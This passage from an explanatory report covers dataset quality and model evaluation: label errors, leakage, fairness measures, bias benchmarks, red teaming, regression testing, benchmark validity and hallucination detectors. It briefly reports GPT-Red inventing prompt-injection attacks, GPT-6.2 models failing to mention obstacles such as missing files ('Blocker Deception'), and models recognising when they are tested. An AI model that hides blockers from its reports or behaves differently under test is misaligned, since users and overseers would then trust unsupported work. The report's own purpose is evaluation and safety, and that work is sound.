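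Northcutt and colleagues' method for finding wrong labels starts with a model that estimates the probability of each class for examples whose labels it hasn't trained on. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how often examples of one class carry the label of another, and therefore how many labels are wrong. If the estimate is 500, it flags the 500 examples with the lowest margin, which is the probability of the given label minus that of the most likely alternative. For example, if a picture is labelled "cheetah" and the model gives cheetah a probability of 5% and tiger 90%, the margin is −85 percentage points. Five people then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a random sample of the flagged examples was reviewed. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

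On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 5.8% for ImageNet (photographs) and 10.1% for QuickDraw (sketches). The true rates are probably higher, since nobody checked the examples that the method hadn't flagged.

People confirmed only 51% of the flagged errors on average, and only 26% in the image set CIFAR-100. Deleting every flagged example would therefore remove many correctly labeled ones, probably including a disproportionate number of unusual cases, such as a photograph of a runway taken from inside a cockpit and labeled "airplane". Even a confirmed error may have no simple correction. A majority of the checkers agreed on the model's alternative for only 1,428 of the 2,916 wrong labels in ImageNet. For the rest, they decided that both labels applied or that neither did, or they couldn't agree.

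Wrong labels in a test set can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled examples, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels didn't change the overall ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, because there were too few errors, but it could with noisier data. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the prevalence of mislabelled examples rose by 6%. These models are old, but the larger ones' behaviour points to a general weakness in using models to find wrong labels. If labellers make the same mistake consistently, a model can learn it and fail to flag the wrong labels.

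### Duplicates and leakage

Leakage occurs when the way people collect or prepare data gives a model clues that it won't have in real use. A simple case is a test set that contains copies of training examples. Suppose a model has memorised its training data and gets 70% of new examples right. If 20% of the test examples are copies, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types of leakage. Most of them come down to one of these problems:

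| Problem | Example | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in both sets | The same X-ray appears in the training and test data | Remove duplicates before splitting the data |
| Preparing both sets together | Averages used to fill in missing values include the test data | Split first, then calculate from the training data only |
| An input that gives away the answer | A model predicts high blood pressure from a patient's blood pressure drugs | Ask whether the input would be available and useful at the time of prediction |
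| Related examples | Images of one patient are in both sets | Split by patient |
| Information from the future | A model trains on later events than those in the test | Split by date |
| An unrepresentative test set | A study of autism leaves out borderline cases | Compare the test cases with the people the system is for |

Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, grew from 22 reviews in 17 scientific fields, which had found leakage in 294 papers, to 41 reviews in 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that 648 is a vast underestimate, because researchers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the studies they sample. Among the listed reviews, the share of papers with problems ranges from 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of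 satellite imaging. The reviews used different standards and didn't sample science as a whole, so they don't give an overall rate.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined studies that predicted civil wars. Four papers had reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage. In one, for example, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. The errors were in the code and data, so readers could not have found them from the papers alone.

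Programs can find exact copies and enforce a split by patient or date, but deciding whether an input gives away the answer requires knowledge of the subject. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose a form with 21 questions in which researchers explain why their results don't depend on leakage. The form makes errors easier to spot, but others can verify the answers only if they can rerun the analysis. Companies can also try the model on a small number of real cases. If its accuracy there is much lower than in the test, leakage is one likely explanation.

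### Datasheets and how often people complete them

Several of these checks depend on facts that aren't in the data, such as how people chose the patients. In 2021, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a datasheet covers why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected, processed and labelled it, what it is and isn't suitable for, and who maintains it. The writer of a datasheet for the health algorithm's data could have warned that costs reflect access to care as well as illness, if they had noticed the problem.

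Many datasets have little or no documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets that were on the sharing platform Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a non-empty dataset card, a short document similar to a datasheet, although those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among datasets with a card, 86% of the 100 most popular had completed all the recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Even in the cards of the 100 most popular, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

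Researchers document a dataset more fully when they publish a paper about it. *CroissantMiner* (2026) found that 602 such papers covered an average of 64% of 30 standard items. More than 90% discussed limitations, but fewer than 25% reported when the data were collected or what was missing, which someone checking for bias or leakage would need to know. For models, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found that automatically generated lists of a model's components still often omitted its datasets and limitations.

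A dataset can also have a complete datasheet that doesn't reveal unreliable labels in one part of the data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined a dataset of extreme speech from four countries whose documentation was otherwise exemplary. Agreement among labellers in the Kenyan part had a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The documentation described the dataset as a whole, so a reader could easily have assumed that the Kenyan labels were as reliable as the rest.

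### What still works for web-scale text

Language models train on far more text than people can read, and most of it has no labels or fixed fields, but finding duplicates still works well at this scale. A program can reduce each page to a short code and keep only one page for each code. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, reports that this cut a collection of 38.7 billion web documents to 12.8 billion. A search for near-copies, such as pages that differ only in their headers, left 9.8 billion. Removing long passages that occurred repeatedly then cut the remaining text by 14%. Similar matching can remove benchmark questions from the training text.

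Deduplication may make models less accurate on rare facts. If ten websites carry copies of the same page about an obscure person, deduplication may leave only one mention of the person's birthday, and the singleton theorem predicts errors on facts that appear only once. Developers deliberately repeat some text, but they choose it by quality score, not by how rare its facts are.

Simple filtering rules are less reliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model that Reflection AI released in November, found that standard rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the text on mathematics, code and science from the technical web pages the company had selected for training. Rules that work for ordinary prose can therefore create a new skew, just as C4's block list removed a disproportionate share of African American Language. Reflection sorted pages by subject first and used different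 rules for each subject.

Quality classifiers, which score pages automatically, have a similar problem. On a small set of difficult pages chosen and labelled by people, two widely used open classifiers had AUROCs of 65% and 52%, where 50% is guessing. Reflection's classifier reached 91%. It reached 95% on ordinary web pages, but it had an advantage there because the correct answers came from a language model like the one that had labelled its training data. A high score for a page also doesn't mean that what the page says is true.

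When a dataset is too large to check record by record, developers check samples. Reflection had a model grade several thousand pages for each subject, and its staff looked at what each proposed rule would remove. Sampling catches common faults but usually misses rare ones. A random sample of 5,000 pages has a 95% chance of missing a fault that affects one page in 100,000. Such a fault would affect about 970,000 of the 97 billion pages that Reflection had left after removing exact copies.

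Some developers argue that cleaning data matters less than one might expect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that models pretrained on low-quality text still learn to predict text surprisingly well, although a very small model seemed to do better with filtered data. But a model can predict text well and still repeat a popular myth.

A team can document a whole corpus but not every page in it. *Olmo 3* lists its sources and their shares, with 76% of the training text from Common Crawl and 14% from academic PDFs. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives shares for broad categories, including 5% for web pages in languages other than English, but describes part of its web data only as coming from third-party providers. A team can use such figures to identify languages in which a model may be weak, but not to find which facts about a particular person are missing or wrong. It has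 to look for those errors in the model's answers.

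## Testing a model's behaviour before release

Teams usually test a finished model on cases kept out of training and average the results. Because that average can hide poor results for a small group, slice evaluation measures each slice of the data separately. A slice can be a group of people, a type of camera or a length of document. The evaluation should also cover combinations, since the British face search software did far worse on Black women than on Black men. But a team that checks many slices will also find differences that are due to chance. If a model is equally good on 20 slices and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one slice will seem different. A suspicious slice therefore needs a second test on new cases. The average can also still hide poor results in slices that nobody thought to check.

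### Three measures of fairness

When a model decides who gets something, a team can compare groups in several ways. Three measures are common:

- Equal selection rates: the model selects the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: it misses the same share of the people who qualify, and wrongly selects the same share of those who don't.
- Calibration within groups: a given score or decision means the same thing in each group. If 80% of the selected people in one group qualify, so do 80% in the other.

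These can conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of them really do qualify. Suppose a hospital uses a program to choose patients for extra care. There are 100 patients in group A, of whom 50 need the care, and 100 in group B, of whom 20 need it. Here are three possible programs, each of which satisfies one measure:

| What is equal (results for A / B) | Patients selected | Missed, of those in need | Selected, of those not in need | In need, of those selected |
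|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 35% / 35% | 30% / 0% | 0% / 19% | 100% / 57% |
| Error rates | 45% / 24% | 20% / 20% | 10% / 10% | 89% / 67% |
| Meaning of the decision | 60% / 20% | 4% / 20% | 24% / 5% | 80% / 80% |

The first program ranks patients perfectly within each group but still makes different errors in the two groups, because 35 places are too few for A and too many for B. In each group, 5% of the patients the third program leaves out need care, so a "no" also means the same for everyone.

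The conflict between the last two measures follows from a formula. Let p be the base rate, t the share of patients in need whom the program selects, and f the share of the others whom it selects. The share of selected patients who are in need is

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

If a program selects 80% of patients in need (t) and 10% of other patients (f), then 89% of the patients it selects are in need when the base rate is 50%, as in group A, and 67% when it is 20%, as in group B. For a program that finds anyone in need, these two percentages can match only if f is zero. By the same argument, the percentages of unselected patients who are in need can match only if t is 100%. So when base rates differ, only a program that never makes a mistake can have the same t and f for both groups and also match on these percentages. That program would select 50% of A and 20% of B, which violates the requirement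 of equal selection rates.

Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk in both groups. Both claims could be true, because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version of this in 2016, during the dispute.

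The most important measure depends on whom an error harms. A team might worry most about missing patients in need when a program selects people for extra care, and about picking out innocent people when it selects them for police searches. The team can equalise one measure by setting a different threshold for each group, but it then treats two people with the same score differently, which many people consider unfair in itself and may be unlawful.

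All three measures also depend on the outcome the team checks against. A calibration test of the American health algorithm against costs would have found little wrong, but the same test against illness exposed the bias.

### Tests of single behaviours

Accuracy figures, even by slice, don't show what a model gets wrong. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a remedy from software engineering. Their method, CheckList, starts with a list of abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. For each ability, the team writes up to three types of test:

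- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. "The food is not poor" should count as positive or neutral.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing "Sharon" with "Erin" in a message about airport staff.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a message to an airline shouldn't make the program rate it as more positive.

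The last two types of test don't need a set of correct answers, because they only compare the model's outputs with each other. This means a team can run them on any collection of real messages. The team can also generate many more cases from templates, by filling the gaps in a sentence with words from lists.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Three were commercial products, and one was RoBERTa, an open model that had scored 94.8% on a standard test. The failure rates were:

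| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| Swap a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Negate a negative ("not poor") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| Negate praise, with neutral words in between | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.2% |

The products date from 2019, so the figures are mainly useful as evidence that a system can have good average scores and still fail grossly. Some failures did not reflect a flaw in what the model had learned. RoBERTa failed 81.8% of tests with plainly neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." It had been trained only on positive and negative examples, and the researchers counted its answer as neutral if it gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds. A team should therefore examine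 a few individual failures before relying on a failure rate.

CheckList also helped the team behind a commercial program of this type find new bugs, although they had already tested the program extensively and customers were using it. In a separate study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

The same three types work for current language models. The hiring experiments with Black and White names were invariance tests. Asking the same questions under different penalties for errors is a directional test. GPT-5 mini failed it because its error rate hardly changed when the penalty rose a hundredfold. For agents, a minimum functionality test can be a whole task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one in which the model has to finish a job without overwriting a user's changes to the files. (A system card is a developer's description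 of a new model and the tests it ran.) OpenAI gives one score for avoiding damage and another for both avoiding damage and completing the task. The second score is needed because a model that did nothing would never overwrite anything. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on the first score and equally well on the second.

Language models are harder to test for bias because their answers can vary from one attempt to the next. If a model changes its hiring decision in 4% of cases when it sees the same application twice, a change in 5% of cases when the applicant's name is swapped is little evidence of bias. Testers also need to repeat the unchanged prompt and check whether the changed decisions favour one group.

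### Tests for social bias

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides bias tests into two families, one of which is counterfactual tests. These compare sentences that are the same except for the group they mention, such as "The Black man was aggressive" and "The White man was aggressive", a pair in the style of the benchmark CrowS-Pairs. The tester checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Over many pairs, a model without a preference would assign the stereotypical sentence the higher probability about half the time.

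Pairs like these give the tester a lot of control, but they are easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite a pair in which a Black woman and a White man each say that they love a song. If a program rates the two sentences differently, the tester can't tell whether race or sex was responsible. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal.

Prompt-based tests examine what a model writes when it completes a sentence or answers a question. The best-known is BBQ, which covers nine characteristics such as age, religion and disability. The earlier question about who planted a bomb is one of BBQ's ambiguous questions, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. Another version adds facts that show who did it, and the model should then name that person even if the answer goes against the stereotype. BBQ also reverses its questions, for example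 by asking who was innocent, much as Bladon and Bent did with their disputes between countries.

For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers among those that name someone − 1)

Suppose a model correctly answers "can't tell" 90 times out of 100, and picks the stereotyped person 8 times and the other person twice. Its bias score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 6%. If it had picked each person five times, the score would be zero, although its accuracy would be the same. A model that always answered "can't tell" would also score zero, but it would get every question that has a definite answer in the text wrong. A report that gives results only for the ambiguous half of the questions omits those errors.

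OpenAI and Anthropic both published BBQ results in system cards in 2025. Bias is less prominent in the newer cards. The first nine sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have headings for health, hallucinations, alignment and several other subjects, but none for bias or fairness, though a result could still appear under a broader heading. Even so, an employer who wants to use the model for hiring would be wise to run a name-swap test on its own vacancies.

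A good BBQ score is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. The questions have been public since 2021, so models may have trained on them, and models that pass direct tests of prejudice can still show bias in more realistic tasks. Zhang and colleagues add that most bias tests are only in English. English tests can't check for the problems that grammatical gender creates in Spanish or French.

### How much a clean result proves

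If a model passes n independent tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3/n. This is the rate p at which the probability of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. So 300 tests with no failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 1%, and 50 such tests on one group with a rate as high as 6%. A team that wants to rule out a rate above 0.1% for each of ten groups needs about 3,000 tests per group, or 30,000 in all, with no failures.

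The bound assumes that the tests are independent. If 300 sentences come from 30 templates with ten names each, and all ten names pass or fail together, the team has effectively run 30 tests and the bound is about 10%.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the face search used by British police. At the strictest setting, 3,914 searches for people outside the database produced no false matches. This puts an upper bound of 0.08% on the false match rate, which would allow 19 false matches in 25,000 such searches, roughly the number police run in a month. But the test had only 401 volunteers. If several pictures of one person tend to succeed or fail together, it is safer to count people than searches, and the bound rises to 0.7%, which would allow almost 190 false matches.

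The bound also holds only if the tests resemble what users will ask the model to do. A bound calculated from three hundred easy questions doesn't apply to the failure rate on hard ones.

Some failures are too rare to appear reliably in a test set small enough for a person to read. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its policy on harassment. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 replies would contain no violations 92% of the time, and testers would need about 35,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

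### Searching for failures

Red teaming finds rare failures with less effort than sampling typical cases, because people or other models search for the cases most likely to go wrong. To find the failures this report covers, a red team might ask for biographies of minor public figures, describe the same symptoms in two dialects, or hide a contradiction on page 40 of a contract.

OpenAI uses both people and programs to test its models, mostly by looking for ways around their safeguards. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it ran one automated search that used more than 700,000 hours of chip time. It also trained a model called GPT-Red to invent new attacks and improve them by competing against a defending model. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red is particularly good at attacks that hide instructions in text a model reads. This is typical of automated searches, which find many examples of whatever their developers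 reward them for finding.

A red team can show that a failure exists but not how common it is, because it deliberately searches for failures. It could find ten invented biographies in an afternoon even if the model is usually reliable. If it finds nothing, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because its attempts aren't a random sample. How much that result means depends on the searchers' skill, time and knowledge of the subject, all of which a system card ought to describe.

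A team's findings are more useful if it keeps them for later tests. OpenAI built a test from attacks its red teams had devised. It also reproduces newly reported attacks, fixes the weaknesses and tests again. Teams can do the same with ordinary errors. The only subsection on hallucinations in the GPT-6 Astra card covers performance in cases that users flagged.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

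A regression test runs the same cases on the old and new versions of a model to find out what has got worse. The team should compare the results case by case, because the totals can hide new failures. If the old version passes 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one passes 955, the new version may have fixed 30 failures and introduced 25, and users whose work depended on those 25 cases will notice. With language models, part of such a change is due to chance, so the team should run the newly failed cases several times.

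An upgraded model can be worse than its predecessor in one respect. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, substantially reduced these omissions.

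OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception" for this behaviour, but the omission does harm whatever its cause. A user who is told that a report is finished, but not that one of the spreadsheets was missing, will trust figures that lack support. A test that only checked whether the model finished its tasks could have missed the change.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less reassured by the unchanged scores. He expects tests to become more misleading and tasks more demanding as models improve, so he thinks developers are falling behind if scores only hold steady. This is a judgement about where the technology is heading, which the scores can't prove or disprove.

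For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also ran a regression test on real conversations before release:

1. It took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, using only those of users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.
2. It removed the last reply from each and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one.
3. A program labelled the new replies for violations of OpenAI's content rules.
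4. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5 as the writer and compared the two rates.

Step 4 simulates GPT-5.5 even though its real replies already existed. Any flaw in the simulation would affect both models, so comparing two simulations mostly cancels it out. OpenAI checked the method by comparing the simulated GPT-5.5 with the real one. The violation rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare violations.

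Only two changes were statistically significant. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm for each comparison and didn't correct for making several. With ten comparisons and no real changes, at least one could look significant up to 65% of the time. Accepting more false alarms is sensible for a warning system, where a missed problem is worse, but it makes each finding less certain.

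The method tests the new model on questions people ask in real use, which few benchmarks do. However, OpenAI left out conversations with images, and the users wrote their messages in response to the old model. The method also needs an automatic way to recognise failures, which is fairly easy for forbidden content but not for an invented date in a reply about a little-known person.

### Why a good score can mislead

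A model can score well on a test because it saw the material in training. In an account of GPT-6 Astra's development, OpenAI reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model could have trained on material about those flaws, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory doesn't explain its lead. With only 20 flaws, however, each one accounts for five percentage points of the score.

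In other cases the suspicion was justified. OpenAI now considers SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software benchmark described earlier, increasingly contaminated. It also found faults in the benchmark's tests and recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Contamination can happen without cheating. Bean, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) that developers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark will gradually select the techniques that suit it, even if no question ever leaks.

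The usual remedies for test questions leaking into training data are to keep some questions secret, to generate new ones regularly, and to put a unique string of characters in the test files so that developers can filter them out. A large gap between a model's scores on public and secret questions is a warning that it may have trained on the public ones. The knowledge test AA-Omniscience has shown almost no gap.

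A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability in question. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

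Many papers also used whatever questions were easiest to get. For example, questions from a school exam that forbids calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score on them doesn't predict how a model handles harder numbers.

In the review, two experts who read the same sample of papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out tests that companies develop and publish outside conferences, which make up much of a system card.

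Tests of a model's behaviour can favour longer answers. In HealthBench, graders check a model's answers to health questions against lists of points, and a longer answer has more chances to include them. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers that averaged 4,222 characters, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 with answers that averaged 1,764. OpenAI therefore deducts about 3 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. After this adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 57.0 to 50.9. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the ranking depend on a non-medical judgement about how much a reader's time is worth.

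Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers first define the ability being tested, separately test any other skills the task requires, sample questions systematically, and study the errors. They accept that few benchmarks will meet every standard. They consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, and object mainly to treating it as a measure of logical reasoning. Researchers can also compare benchmarks with each other, since scores should rise and fall together more closely on tests of the same ability than on tests of different ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this idea to 56 benchmarks.

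Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

Two models can earn the same test score and still behave differently in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Image classifiers had nearly identical accuracy on the standard test but differed far more on pixelated pictures. Models trained to detect eye disease in retinal scans varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The standard test didn't reveal these differences because many different rules fit the training data equally well, and the random numbers determined which one each model learned.

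More test questions of the same kind wouldn't have helped. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests that imitate the conditions of use, such as tests on scans from the clinic's own cameras. For regression testing, this also means that a team that retrains a model on the same data with the same code should rerun every stress test, even if the average score hasn't changed.

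## Flagging unreliable answers before anyone relies on them

If a model gets 90% of test questions right, someone who receives one of its answers still doesn't know whether that answer is right. A detector gives each answer a risk score, so a program can withhold the riskiest ones or send them to a person. Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, which is 50% for random guessing.

### Agreement between repeated answers

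DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday, so asking again was enough to expose the guess. Simply comparing the wording would cause false alarms, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared meanings instead:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. Ten answers were enough in most of their experiments.
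2. Another language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. A program calculates the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It ranges from 0 when all ten answers agree to 2.30 when all ten differ. This version only counts answers, so it works with commercial services that don't provide probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers and performs about as well.

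Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79%, compared with 69% for entropy based on exact wording and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models tested are now old. The step that sorts answers by meaning also makes mistakes. For a question about when a television service was launched, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so the method wrongly flagged the response as unreliable.

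Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and long texts need extra steps. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question.

The method can't detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, just like ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues say they designed it for arbitrary errors, not consistent ones. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found that many of Qwen3 4B's answers to trivia questions had almost no entropy, and that some of these were wrong. Taking token probabilities into account can help when a model keeps giving the same answer with low confidence, but *From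 Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that consistently confident errors remain hard to detect.

### Signals inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether an answer is wrong. It could help because Nguyen and colleagues found that models often carry an internal signal that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway. Running a probe adds almost no computation, but training one requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

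Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to check long answers as the model writes them. They had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label names, dates, citations and similar details as supported or not. The probes learned from these labels to score each token, and a detail's risk is its highest token score. With Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 87%, compared with 71% for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. It rose to 90% when training also slightly changed the model.

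The better probe catches 72% of false details when set to wrongly flag 10% of correct ones. If an answer contains 100 details and ten are false, the probe will flag about seven false details and nine correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for real products. Their probe also targets single details, so it may miss errors in how details are combined. For example, it may miss the false claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1911. The claim contains no invented name or date, but she won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911.

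Probes often do worse on unfamiliar data. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) followed Gao and colleagues in training detectors on single neurons, using six domains including general knowledge, law and computer code. The average AUROC was 78% within a domain and 56% across domains. However, the tasks changed along with the subjects. The financial task, for instance, was to judge whether a phrase was positive or negative, and a mistake there is hardly a hallucination. Transfer between sets of factual questions can be much better. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a detector trained on TriviaQA reached 87% on biomedical questions and 72% on NQ-Open.

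Some of the failures may occur because probes learn shortcuts, such as judging answers by length when wrong answers in the training data tend to be longer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, prevented this by adding the word "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to judge whether the word fitted. Right and wrong answers got each word equally often, so length alone could not show whether the word fitted. After training only on TriviaQA, the probes scored 68% to 74% on another question set, HaluEval, and 57% to 68% on the obscure facts in PopQA. They beat ordinary probes in five of six of these tests, but their lowest scores are still close to guessing.

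Some of the high scores in this field come from flawed tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six test sets and found that four put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a program that compared only the wording of the two answers, without looking inside any model, reached an AUROC of 98%. Bhandari and colleagues avoided this flaw by using only HaluEval's questions and labelling the models' own answers. On HaluBench, which has no answers in the prompt, *PARALLAX* found that trained probes still reached 91%, while methods that need no labelled examples were close to guessing.

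Probes may not be worth using if a model's ordinary output probabilities are available. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that simple measures based on these probabilities detected errors better than probes in every model it tested with more than 410 million parameters, up to 7 billion. Obeso and colleagues found the opposite on long answers, so the better choice probably depends on the task. However, probes can give a warning before the model has written anything. For commercial models whose internals are closed, a probe can read the activity of a second, open model as it processes the same text, as in *Grounding Probes* (2026).

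### Checking claims against sources

Claim checking uses evidence from outside the model. Like HalluHard's judge, a program splits an answer into single claims and looks for documents that support each one. Given the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911," the program would check her birthplace and the prize separately, and a list of Nobel laureates would show that the second claim is wrong. It would find this error even if the model had confidently repeated the claim ten times.

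The drawback is that, according to Obeso and colleagues, one sentence can produce tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and calls to a model. At three searches per claim, an answer with 30 claims takes 90 searches. That may be acceptable for a legal brief, but it is too slow for a live conversation.

Obeso and colleagues also tested their web-search labelling, which checks details instead of full claims. They planted 904 errors in 100 passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. The system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. It would probably do worse on obscure subjects, where there is less evidence to find. The system's mistakes also affect the results for their probes, because it supplied the labels used to train and test them.

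A claim checker can also retrieve a page that repeats a popular myth, or find nothing. If it finds nothing, the claim may be invented or merely obscure, and the program needs a rule for handling it. An alternative that uses fewer resources is to have the model check its own answer before giving it to the user. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes this as one of several layers of protection, along with semantic entropy and retrieval. Without outside documents, however, the model checks its answer against the same knowledge that produced it.

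### How the detectors compare

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same answers for each detector. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | Question answering | Answers from retrieved text | Summaries | Use of software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 68.5% | 61.2% | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| Contradictions between repeated answers (SelfCheckGPT) | 73.7% | 71.3% | 64.4% | 66.5% |
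| Semantic entropy | 62.5% | 51.3% | 52.1% | 60.2% |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 76.0% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 83.2% |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 81.0% | 78.0% | 66.6% | 93.2% |

The probe scores highest in all four columns, but it was trained on other examples from the same datasets, so the table doesn't show how well it would do on unfamiliar data. Perplexity comes second or close to it and takes very little extra computation, because it reuses probabilities from the original answer. No detector was good at finding errors in summaries.

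Semantic entropy did much worse here than in its original study. Two possible reasons are that the benchmark used five repeated answers instead of ten and that its question sets include multiple choice. With four other small models, Phillips and colleagues measured AUROCs of 75% to 88% for semantic entropy on TriviaQA. A team should therefore be cautious about choosing a detector from a single ranking.

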